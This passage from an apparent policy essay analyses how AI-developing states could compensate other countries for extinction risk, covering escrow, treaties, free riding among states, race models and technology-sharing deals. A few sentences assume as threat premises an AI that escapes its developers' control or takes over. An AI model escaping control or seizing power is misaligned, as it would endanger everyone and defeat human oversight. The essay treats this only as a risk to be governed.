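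In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with one that has ordinary shares and no cap. The non-profit kept formal control and received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth some $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI needed enormous sums for computing power, and the investor SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on restructuring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the cap had made sense when it seemed that a single company might dominate the field.

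An invented example, which ignores the non-profit's right to extra shares, shows what the non-profit gave up. Suppose the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company ended up worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but its new 26 per cent stake would be worth $2.6 trillion. If the company ended up worth $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, and its stake would be worth $260 billion. The stake is better for the non-profit at any value below about $1.35 trillion. The change therefore gave the non-profit more from ordinary success but gave investors most of any extreme windfall, which matters most for compensating the world.

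The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have blocked the change, and they won some concessions before allowing it. Foreign governments had no such power, though the mission covered their citizens too. A windfall clause that gave other states a contractual right to the money would be harder to rewrite, but those states would still have to sue in the developer state's courts.

### Payment up front and escrow

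If the developer pays before it builds the AI, the recipient does not have to trust it to pay later. The money's safety then depends on where the recipient puts it. A foreign government can freeze deposits in its own banks, but it cannot recover money already spent on hospitals and training nurses. The developer, however, would be paying for a project that may fail. It would also struggle to raise the full $70 trillion, which is about 17 months of American and Chinese output combined. Advance payment is more practical for a risk of 0.01 per cent, for which the bill is about $700 billion.

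A developer could spread the cost by paying in ordinary government bonds. The recipient could sell them at once, and the developer could hardly default on them afterwards without also defaulting on its own pension funds. But if the United States issued the whole $70 trillion, it would almost triple its federal debt, and investors would demand much higher interest long before it had issued that much.

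*Escrow* places the money with a third party, which releases it when the recipient has met agreed conditions. The United States and Iran used it to end the hostage crisis in January 1981, when neither trusted the other. Washington moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an Algerian account at the Bank of England, and Algeria released the money once the 52 American hostages had left Iran. A separate account, which started with $1 billion, paid American claims against Iran. Iran promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million but later failed to, so escrow protected the money already deposited but did not guarantee further deposits.

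For AI, one year's compensation for a 1 per cent risk would be $1.8 trillion, about the size of Norway's oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. The developer would lose the use of that money while a custodian held it. The custodian would need conditions it could check, and it can check a date or a vote far more easily than whether a company has slowed its research. It would also have to withstand pressure from the developer. A large neutral bank might withstand pressure from today's United States, but probably not from a state that AI had allowed to dominate the world's payment systems and computer networks.

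### Shares and chips abroad

Shares rise in value if the AI succeeds, which is when a developer would be most tempted to break an ordinary promise. But American law governs shares in an American company, even when foreigners own them. Congress could tax away the dividends that foreigners receive, and the company could issue new shares that shrink the foreign stake or move its best business into another firm. A country that sells its shares before the AI arrives avoids these dangers but gives up the gains if the AI succeeds.

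A government can't so easily control chips on another country's soil. In 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). After a quarrel, the host's use of such a site would depend on who runs it. If an American company does, it can withdraw its staff and models and leave the host with only the hardware. A host with its own engineers and software could keep the site running, but it might have nobody to buy replacement chips from. Chips therefore protect the host much better against a short dispute than against a lasting shift in power, and the developer has to accept that it may be equipping a competitor.

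### Instalments tied to milestones

Ukraine's nuclear disarmament shows that instalments can secure an exchange while both sides still have something to withhold, but not promises that must be kept afterwards. Under an agreement of January 1994, Russia was to deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia in the same period. Either side could have stopped if the other did, and the exchange went ahead. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but it annexed Crimea in 2014, when Ukraine no longer had warheads to withhold. Ukraine never had full control over the warheads, which limited its leverage, but it had some while they were on its territory.

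The milestones in an AI deal could be generations of models. An outsider with leverage of 15 might collect 2 before each of five generations, keep supplying the developer throughout, and accept a promise of 5 for afterwards. At no point would either side have given much more than it had received. The arrangement needs people who can tell when a milestone has been reached, and it gives the outsider several chances to renegotiate the price. It fails if progress is sudden. If the third generation made the developer self-sufficient, the outsider would lose the last two payments.

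### Mutual dependence

No contract is needed when both sides would lose from a broken promise. Anthropic says 80 per cent of its consumer use is outside the United States, and many of its staff are foreigners, so The Straits Times predicted in June that the ban was unlikely to last. Competition also protects customers. Reiners recounts that the US government relaxed its controls on Nvidia's chips for China in 2025 because it feared losing the market to Huawei, a Chinese rival.

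Payment can undermine this protection. If a country accepts American AI as compensation and comes to run its hospitals and tax offices on it, starting a dispute with the United States would hurt the country itself, so its leverage falls. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to press weaker ones into policies against their own interests. A recipient can limit the danger by keeping a second supplier or models it can run itself, but it would have to pay more or accept weaker systems.

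A country outside the race can also refuse to give up what the developer state needs. France dropped its objections to the European Union's membership of Pax Silica only after informal assurances that the Union wouldn't have to copy American export controls, for example on Dutch chip-making machines. Europe kept its own say over exports of those machines, its most valuable asset in the AI supply chain. This would protect Europe until a developer state could do without them.

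### Treaties

A treaty can define exactly what each state owes, which the climate pledge did not, so everybody can see when a state defaults. It can also make breaking a promise more politically damaging. Fearon shows that a state's declared intentions carry no information if the state risks nothing by declaring them, because a bluffing state would say the same. An alliance treaty, or a public commitment that voters will punish a leader for abandoning, is more believable because the state or its leader would suffer for breaking it.

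The harm a state suffers from breaking its promise has to be larger than the money it saves. Embarrassment may be enough to keep a state paying a few billion dollars, but probably not $1.8 trillion a year. Governments can also leave most treaties lawfully. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. A long notice period gives other countries time to respond, but this is useful only if they can still do something that harms the departing state.

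The strongest treaties make a promised payment a debt. The United States pledged its "full faith and credit", the same backing it gives its bonds, to the grants it owes the Marshall Islands under their wider agreement, and it has paid them. A country that wants to keep borrowing has a reason to honour such debts even if the creditor is weak. It would lose that reason if AI made it so rich that it no longer needed to borrow.

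Recent agreements on AI require much less. In November 2026, the UAE, Japan, India and others signed a declaration with the United States on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The National reported no American promise of access or money in return.

### When a paid state resumes its opposition

Until the AI exists, the developer also faces the risk that the other side will break its promise. If it paid the Dutch government in advance for ten years of chip-making machines, that government could keep the money and restrict sales in the second year, either to get more money or because it had changed its mind.

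As before, an outsider that gains 3 by obstructing a project it fears won't cooperate for less. If it would gain that much every year, last year's payment doesn't change its choice this year. A yearly payment x therefore keeps both sides to the bargain only if

3 ≤ x ≤ the developer's yearly loss from obstruction.

A loss of 15 from obstruction is well above the level at which the developer would stop paying. If the loss fell to 2, the developer would rather put up with the obstruction and would end the payments.

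A country can't take back some kinds of cooperation, such as a vote at the UN or a machine it has delivered, so a developer state can safely pay for these when they happen. The developer state would want to pay for ongoing cooperation, such as open markets or the supply of spare parts, in stages while it continues.

An outsider might also break the deal in good faith. Voters could elect a party that rejects it, or a serious AI accident could persuade a government that it had badly underestimated the danger. The deal could let a state withdraw if it repaid part of the money, but a poor state would probably have spent it. The developer would then have to write off the payment or punish the country by cutting its aid or its access to AI, which could make a frightened government hostile.

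The danger of a broken bargain is greatest for the developer before the AI exists and for the outsider afterwards. Both are safest if the developer pays as the outsider cooperates, with most of the money paid before the balance of power shifts. Under a windfall pledge, by contrast, the developer pays only when it is at its strongest.

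## Agreement among many states and rival developers

A developer and a single outsider should reach their most valuable deal if bargaining is easy and both honor the agreement. But about 190 states share the risk from frontier AI, and at least two host the companies that create it. Splitting the outsider in the running example into ten equal states shows how larger numbers matter. The fast project harms each state by 6 and the slow one by 1, so if the developer slows down, each state gains 5 and the developer loses 30.

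### Holding out for more

Suppose first that the project needs the consent of all ten outsiders. The slow project brings the developer 70, and each outsider would accept 1, so the developer could compensate all of them and keep 60. But once nine states have signed for 1 each, the developer has 61 left and still can't build without the tenth, which can demand nearly all of that 61. Every outsider would therefore like to sign last. If each asks for 8, the demands total 80, which exceeds the developer's 70, and the project fails, although all eleven states could have gained from it.

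The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only when industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty couldn't reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

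### Leaving the cost to others

If the developer can build without consent, the outsiders have to pay it to hold back. If each of the ten pays 3, they cover the developer's cost of 30, and each ends up 2 better off. In practice the developer would want slightly more than 30, so six states, which together gain exactly 30, could not afford the deal, but seven could.

| States taking part | Payment by each | Net gain to each | Gain to each state that stays out |
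|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 | – |
| 9 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 7 | 4.29 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 6 or fewer | No deal | 0 | 0 |

If nine states will pay anyway, the tenth does better by staying out, because it gets the slower project for free. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked the choice of whether to take part. In a truly voluntary bargain, each party makes that choice first, and only those who join then negotiate. Too few may join, even if those who do always reach the best deal for themselves.

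A group of exactly seven would hold together, since the deal collapses if any one of them leaves. But each state would rather be one of the three outside. If they can't coordinate and each joins with the same probability, joining and staying out are equally attractive when that probability is about 29 per cent. At least seven states then join less than 1 per cent of the time. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, notes that in Dixit and Olson's model the chance of an efficient result falls as the group grows.

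Dixit and Olson also find that very small bargaining costs can prevent the efficient outcome. If sending negotiators costs each state 0.75, members of a group of seven would lose by joining. Members of a group of eight would still gain, but any of them could leave and let the other seven pay. No group forms, even though each of the ten states would be 1.25 better off if they all joined.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) found that players in a laboratory experiment fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. Letting them talk beforehand made little difference. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* found in another experiment that only a few players joined a coalition when the rules made members act for their full mutual benefit.

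A defender of Coase could object that these examples don't meet his conditions, because nobody has a right to exclude the states that don't pay. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) discuss this objection in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*. The objection may successfully defend the theorem, but it doesn't help with extinction risk, because nobody can make the world safer for Japan without also making it safer for Malawi.

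Ellingsen and Paltseva also show that a party can gain by staying out even when non-contributors can be excluded. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they share the cost of the good cable, each gains 8. But if one family refuses to contribute, the other does better to install the cheaper cable and sell access to it for 10. The family that refused then gains 10, and the one that installed the cable gains 5. States that wanted a shared computing centre could end up with a small one for the same reason.

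The result depends on assuming that a family that stays out can't make its own offer, and Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that this is debatable. In their later model, from *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two parties always reach an efficient deal, but with more than two, voluntary participation can still rule out every efficient outcome.

Opposition to a project has the same weakness as payment. Suppose that sanctions by at least seven of the ten states would force the developer to slow down, and that each state imposing them loses 3 in trade. Three states can drop out, saving 3 each, without changing the result. Each of the remaining seven is 2 better off than it would be without sanctions, so the developer can break the coalition by paying one of them slightly more than 2. Avoiding the slowdown saves the developer 30. When many states share the leverage, a developer can therefore prevent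 effective opposition by paying very little.

### Contracts that need enough signatures

One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if all ten states sign and pay 3 each. Each state then gains 2 by signing and nothing by refusing. But if only nine sign, they could still gain 1.67 each by going ahead without the tenth, and the tenth state knows this. The condition therefore works only if the others would really abandon a deal that still benefits them.

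A threshold of seven is more believable, because six states can't afford to go ahead, but it lets three states benefit without paying. The states could draw lots to decide which seven pay. Each of the seven would owe 4.29 and would have a reason to pay it, because the deal requires all seven. Before the draw, each state's expected gain would be 2, the same as if all ten paid. Governments might balk at a lottery, but they could instead choose the seven richest states to pay.

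Strict conditions for taking effect let holdouts block a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have not, so the treaty is still not in force.

Dixit and Olson conclude that a form of coercion can restore efficiency. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 for staying out would make the tenth state join the other nine. The Montreal Protocol similarly penalizes countries outside the treaty by restricting trade with them in ozone-destroying chemicals. A group of non-developer states would find this harder with AI, because the developers control most of the technology the group would want to withhold.

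### Hidden losses and exaggerated claims

The analysis so far assumes that all parties know one another's gains and losses. In reality, a government that is buying restraint has reason to understate its fear, and one that is selling consent has reason to overstate its own. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, because of such incentives, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy if the two sides can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists (explained in Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, 2000).

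Suppose that the developer's cost of slowing down and the outsider's gain could each be anything from 0 to 100, and that each side knows only its own figure. In the best available procedure, both sides name a price at the same time. If the outsider's offer is at least as high as the developer's demand, the outsider pays the average of the two. The developer then does best by asking for two-thirds of its true cost plus 25, and the outsider does best by offering two-thirds of its true gain plus about 8.

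In the running example, where the cost is 30 and the gain is 50, the developer asks for 45 and the outsider offers about 42. They therefore make no deal, although a deal would have left them 20 better off in total. Across all possible cases, they lose 16 per cent of the available gains.

The theorem has exceptions. If everybody knows that the gain exceeds the cost, a fixed price between the two allows an efficient deal. Such a deal may also be possible when the parties' private values are correlated, as governments' fears about AI probably are.

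The developer's private knowledge of its own project could be more damaging. Suppose more capable projects are both more profitable and more dangerous, so that slowing any project is worth five-thirds as much to outsiders as it costs the developer. If slowing it costs 30, for example, it is worth 50. The outsiders know only that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60. If they offer 30, only developers with costs below 30 accept. Those developers' costs average 15, so their restraint is worth 25 on average, and the outsiders lose 5. They would lose at any other price too. Ausubel and colleagues show that in cases like this, no voluntary procedure produces a deal if restraint is worth less than twice its cost. Being allowed to inspect the project would therefore help outsiders more than bargaining harder.

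The problem gets worse with more parties when everyone must consent. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, assume that each party's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. Under mild conditions, the chance that the parties approve a worthwhile project falls towards zero as their number grows. This can happen even when everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

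Suppose, for example, that each of the ten states would lose anything from 0 to 12 from the fast project, and the developer offers its entire gain of 100, or 10 to each. Each state has a five in six chance of accepting, so all ten accept only about 16 per cent of the time. If 190 states shared the same total harm and the same offer, the chance would be practically zero. The slow project is much easier to agree on. If no state could lose more than 2 from it, the developer could pay every state 2 and keep 50.

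### Two developers and one risk

When countries outside the race ask for compensation, the United States can say that China would have created the risk anyway, and China can say the same about the United States. Whether this is a good excuse depends on how the risks combine. Suppose each country's project would carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction on its own. If the two risks are independent, running both projects creates a 19 per cent risk, and cancelling one removes 9 percentage points. Each country is then responsible for nearly all of the risk its project would carry alone.

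But perhaps only the first project to finish matters, because it either takes over or kills everybody. The risk is then 10 per cent whether there is one project or two. Neither developer adds to the risk the other already creates, so if each pays only for the risk it adds, the outsiders get nothing.

California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A drug made by many companies had harmed the plaintiff before birth, and she couldn't tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed liability in proportion to each company's share of the market. States could divide a bill for AI risk among developers in proportion to their computing power, but the developers would have to agree.

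Paying one developer to slow down may also achieve little. If its rival doesn't slow down, the outsiders might gain 10 instead of 50, which is too little to cover the developer's cost of 30. A deal with both developers could achieve more. It could also cost less, because much of the cost of slowing down comes from falling behind a rival. If each developer lost only 12 when both slowed, the outsiders could pay the total of 24 in return for a gain of 50.

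### Why rivals race at a loss

Developers may keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of mental work. As the number of companies grows, they put more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

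In the same model, if one company can convince the others that it will go more slowly, they should slow down too. Paying one developer to slow down could therefore reduce the danger from its rivals' projects as well as its own, provided the rivals believe it will do so.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two states. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state and I the cost of deploying the AI. If the winner takes everything, each state compares two results:

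Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state deploys first or lets its rival deploy, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000 and the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth −20 and letting the rival deploy is worth −100, so both states rush to deploy. If D doubles, these values fall to −120 and −200, and the advantage of deploying first is still 80.

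A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to race. If it thinks the rival's AI would be safe only 80 per cent of the time, letting the rival deploy is worth −200, and the advantage of going first grows to 180. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium", which grows as the feared catastrophe gets worse.

This result assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. If both wait, each gets 0, which is better than −20, so a mutual pause would hold once each state trusted the other to keep it. If the catastrophe were much milder, with a D of 50 for example, deploying first would be worth 75, and each state would be tempted to break the pause. A greater shared danger therefore makes an agreement easier to keep. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly find that cooperation is stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of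 moving first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way.

The disagreement is partly about whether the United States and China can still stop racing. *Against Racing to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that racing is in nobody's interest because cooperation and careful deterrence would bring most of the promised benefits of racing at much less risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, also disputes the claim that one side must build AGI because the other will. But both governments would have to believe the danger is large, and at least one publicly dismisses it.

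Tan suggests that sharing the prize could stop the rush. In the example with a D of 1,000, neither state would gain by deploying first if the winner had to give the loser about 45 per cent of V. If the money went to bystanders instead, the winner would have to give up about 89 per cent, because paying bystanders makes winning less attractive without making losing any less bad. A deal between the two developers could therefore stop the rush with about half the payment needed in a deal with everybody else, if the loser could trust the winner to pay.

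### When developers bid for support

Rivalry between developers helps outside states that have cooperation to sell. A single developer might value a state's cooperation at 15 but pay almost nothing for it, because the state has nobody else to sell to. If a rival would pay 12, the state can get at least 12. If the first developer would also lose 10 if the rival got that cooperation, it would pay up to 25.

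Egypt gained from this kind of competition in the 1950s. The United States and Britain offered to help finance the Aswan High Dam, partly to keep the Soviet Union out. They withdrew the offer in 1956, and the Soviet Union later provided the money. In an AI auction, though, neither bidder would offer to slow down.

### Bargaining through blocs

Blocs can reduce free riding by making each buyer's contribution necessary. If the ten states form two blocs of five, each bloc gains 25 from the slow project. Neither can cover the developer's 30 alone, so each has a reason to pay 15 for a net gain of 10. A single bloc of seven would work less well because it could afford the whole 30, and the other three states would leave it to pay.

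The blocs still have to collect from their own members. The European Union has an advantage because it has a compulsory common budget and can decide most trade policy by weighted majority. The Group of 77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries, has no such power over its members. But when the EU needs unanimity, a single member can hold up a decision. Hungary delayed a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine for about seven weeks in the winter of 2023–24.

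A bloc's voting rule can also change the offer it gets. In *Bargaining collectively*, Bond and Eraslan (2006) consider a large group that votes on a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with equal terms for everyone. In their example, creditors can liquidate a company for $100 or accept a share of its future income, which will be $100 or $200. Each creditor has some private information about which is more likely. The company offers half of its future income under majority rule, but has to offer more under unanimity because at least one creditor will always reject half.

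But unanimity can sometimes be easier to win than a majority. If the income will be either $150 or $200, the company offers two-thirds under majority rule but can win approval with less under unanimity. When unanimity is required, a creditor's vote matters only if all the others have accepted. Their acceptance suggests that they have seen good news, so creditors with doubts accept too. Countries voting on an offer of AI access whose value they can't judge could make the same mistake.

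Blocs that included states with leverage would help poor countries most. Malawi would benefit from a bloc with the Netherlands, which has leverage because of its chip-making machines, but the Dutch would need a reason to share the compensation they could win.

### Could AI agents make the bargain easier?

Krier proposes giving everybody an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them at very little cost. Krier is thinking mostly of neighbours, drivers and property developers, and suggests only tentatively that such agents might one day help with disputes between states. The agents could certainly draft conditional contracts, test thousands of ways to divide a bill, or run the lottery that picks seven payers out of ten.

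But free riding is a harder problem for this bargain than finding the victims or drafting the contract, since everyone on Earth is exposed and 190 governments already have diplomats. A state that gains by letting others pay would still gain if negotiation were free, and a loyal agent would advise it to stay out. *Coasean Keep-away*, by Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, also questions the assumption that parties will reach an efficient deal whenever there is no obvious obstacle, since some transaction costs are voluntary.

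Krier suggests a "bargaining club" to deal with holdouts. Each member privately enters the lowest payment it would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer at a common price. He thinks members would be honest, because exaggerating could prevent a deal and wouldn't raise a member's own payment. But if every member has to be satisfied, the highest entry sets the price, so the member who enters it may be able to gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine states would accept 6 for the fast project and the tenth wants 8. The club asks for 8 each, or 80 in all. If the tenth state enters 9.5 instead, the developer still gains from paying 95, and that state gets 1.5 more.

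Krier would discourage high claims by charging members a percentage of whatever they claim, and by making a coalition that blocks a deal compensate those who lose from the veto. A city could impose these rules on homeowners, but states have no authority above them that could do the same. The rules would also penalize governments that sincerely fear the risk, not only those that inflate their claims out of greed. A government that honestly believed no payment could make up for the risk would owe the largest charge.

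## How payment changes the risk itself

A deal can fully compensate outside countries without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Whether it reduces that risk depends on what the developer has to do to receive a payment or avoid making one.

### Three contracts compared

In the running example, the fast project brings the developer 100 and harms the outsider by 60, while the slow one brings 70 and harms the outsider by 10. The table compares three contracts. Under a flat payment, the developer pays the outsider 60 to accept the project, whether it is fast or slow. Under a charge for harm, the developer pays 60 if it builds fast and 10 if it builds slowly. Under a payment for restraint, the outsider pays the developer 40, but only if the project is slow.

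| Contract | Developer's result if fast | Developer's result if slow | Developer's choice | Outsider's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 | 70 | Fast | −60 |
| Flat payment | 40 | 10 | Fast | 0 |
| Charge for harm | 40 | 60 | Slow | 0 |
| Payment for restraint | 100 | 110 | Slow | −50 |

A flat payment of any size costs the developer the same whichever project it builds, so the fast project stays ahead by 30, as it is without a deal (100 to 70). The charge for harm costs 50 more for the fast project, which puts the slow one ahead, 60 to 40. The outsider ends with 0 under both contracts, but the developer pays 60 under the flat payment and only 10 under the charge. The flat payment therefore leaves the developer worse off and the world in more danger.

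How the payment is calculated therefore matters as much as its size. The developer switches to the slow project if it would have to pay over 30 more for building fast than for building slowly. A charge for harm achieves this if it covers more than 60 per cent of the harm. At 50 per cent, the developer would have 70 left from the fast project after paying and 65 from the slow one, so it would still build fast.

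With flat payments, nobody needs to check what the developer is building. But a developer that can build without consent would agree to pay a flat 60 only if the outsider's leverage were at least 60, whereas it would accept the full charge for harm if that leverage were at least 40. If the leverage were below 40, the developer would reject both contracts, build fast and put up with the outsider's opposition.

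The timing of payment causes another difficulty. Money paid before the AI exists is the hardest for the developer to take back, but it can't influence how fast the developer builds if that decision comes after the payment. A refundable deposit would deal with both problems. The developer could put 60 into escrow at the start and get 50 back if it built the slow project. It would end with 40 from the fast project or 60 from the slow one, as under the charge for harm, and the outsider wouldn't have to trust the developer to pay later.

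### How buying acquiescence can raise the risk

Opposition sometimes slows a dangerous project, and a developer that pays opponents to drop their opposition removes that protection. Suppose one of ten outside states makes a part the developer needs. Withholding the part would reduce the harm to each of the ten states by 0.8 units but lose the seller 0.5 units in trade. The seller would gain 0.3 units overall by withholding the part, so it will supply the part for any extra payment above 0.3. The other nine states would then suffer 7.2 units more harm in total than if the seller had withheld the part, and they would receive no compensation.

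A share of the profits can also lead the recipient to prefer the fast project. Suppose the developer's 100 from the fast project is 140 in profits minus 40 for the danger to its own citizens, and its 70 from the slow one is 80 minus 10. The developer promises a tenth of its profits to one of the ten outside states, which receives 14 if the project is fast and 8 if it is slow. After subtracting its own share of the harm, which is 6 or 1 respectively, the state is left with 8 from the fast project and 7 from the slow one, so it now prefers the fast one. If all ten states split the same tenth of the profits, each would still prefer the slow project by a wide margin. A developer that wanted allies would therefore do better to give larger shares to a few useful states.

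Profit sharing makes speed less rewarding for the developer, because the developer gives away part of the extra profit while its citizens still bear all of their danger. With these numbers, the developer would have to give away more than half of its profits before it preferred the slow project, and the highest rate in the windfall clause is half.

Paying in technology adds dangers that cash does not. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to advanced AI could help more people carry out intrusive surveillance or develop biological weapons. The damage would cross borders, and it could be worst in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond. Shared computing power could also help new developers reach the frontier, which is partly the aim, but more competition may push every company to cut safety testing. Dennis and colleagues think these harms could outweigh the benefits of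 sharing.

Developers could reduce the danger by keeping their models on their own servers and limiting what users can do with them. Cloud companies could check that customers aren't using shared chips to train high-risk models. Controls built into the chips might also help, though they need much more research. But all of these safeguards leave the payer in control. A payer that can stop a terrorist from using a model can usually stop a government as well, so the safest kinds of access are also the easiest to withdraw.

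### How sharing can lower the risk

Countries excluded from foreign AI can become competitors by building their own. Stanford FSI, an international-studies institute, observes that many middle powers and emerging economies worry more about dependence on foreign AI than about rogue AI or biological attacks. The Fable 5 cut-off added to that worry and strengthened the case for building AI at home. Reliable access might persuade some of these countries not to do so. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends offering other countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power.

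The benefit of paying a government to stay out of the race depends on how the projects' risks combine. If each project independently carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, adding a third would raise the total risk from 19 to 27 per cent, and preventing that would be worth a large payment. If the risk comes only from the first project to finish, paying a country that is far behind to stay out would reduce it very little.

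Defensive tools protect the giver as well as the recipient. Dennis and colleagues mention software against cyberattacks and AI that looks for dangerous pathogens in public health data. They also note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China, because a collision in orbit endangers everyone's satellites. Defensive tools would be more useful against misuse of AI than against a system that had escaped its developers' control.

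Governments don't always share safety technology, even when everyone faces the danger. The United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007 but withheld it from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2000. The political scientist Ding compares these cases, and his findings suggest that sharing depends on the features of the technology and how the assistance is given, as well as on the donor's motives.

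Paying in computing power could also slow frontier AI development. Advanced chips are scarce, and a developer can't train its next model on chips it has given away. Dennis and colleagues count this as an obstacle, since leading states won't want to fall behind and poorer countries might have to wait longer for AI's benefits. But for reducing extinction risk, the slowdown could be the payment's most useful effect.

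### Trading technology for a promise not to race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary GovAI working paper, analyzes when a leading state can keep a rival out of an AI race by sharing technology with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they don't build bombs.

Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and runs over many periods. Each state has a stock of ordinary AI discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In each period, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. Each new discovery at the frontier has some chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period and the other state loses.

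Before the race ends, the leader gains a fixed amount each period from a discovery that only it has. Once both states have the discovery, they split that amount equally, so the leader loses half of it by sharing.

Under the deal, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the deal ends permanently and they go back to competing. While the deal lasts, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Accidents in each period are half as frequent as in a race because only one state is experimenting.

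Whether both sides keep to the deal can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time, one discovery in ten is transformative, and the loser's loss is four times the winner's gain. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it could easily overtake. If the lead is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. Both cooperate only when the lead is two. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

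Higher stakes can make the deal easier to sustain. If losing were only a quarter as bad as in that example, the deal would fail at every gap. The laggard would accept it, but the leader would no longer fear a race enough to share.

Whether states race or share also depends on how valuable ordinary AI discoveries are. If their value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own, so the leader doesn't need to share anything. If their value is somewhat higher and accidents do serious damage, the leader may share with even a very distant laggard to keep it from causing more accidents. If their value is very high, both states race regardless of the gap between them.

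Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays in money. The gap then grows as the leader advances. Once the laggard is too far behind to race, the leader can stop paying. A laggard that sees this coming will start racing before that point. The leader, expecting this, stops paying even earlier, and the deal can collapse from the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it preserves the laggard's leverage by keeping it close enough to be a threat.

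However, money works in some cases where technology does not. Technology has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably far off, so it would lose much of that advantage if transformative AI were close.

The deal can work without perfect monitoring. In some versions, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but the laggard still keeps its promise because research is expensive and an accident would reveal the research. In others, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule.

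Small changes in what the leader shares could still start a race. In the numerical example, an extra gift that narrowed the gap from two discoveries to one would make the laggard break the deal. In a related model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022) find that a laggard that isn't very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A generous transfer could let it catch up.

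The technology-sharing model is of limited use for compensation mainly because it covers only potential competitors. The leader shares technology to stop a rival's research, and Malawi has no frontier research to stop. The leader's own research continues as before. The model also leaves out extinction, since each accident does a fixed amount of harm and the winner of the race simply profits. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban on the most dangerous technologies might be better for humanity than a bargain between two competitors.

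They also assume that recipients do no harm with shared technology. Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt this. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries without them objected that they would get nothing in return. The final text of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving such help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. But one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is one likely reason, and American and Soviet protection of allies is another.

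The nuclear bargain mostly restrained the recipients. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises agreed to give up their own weapons but set no date, and all five still have them.

### Whose conduct the proposals restrain

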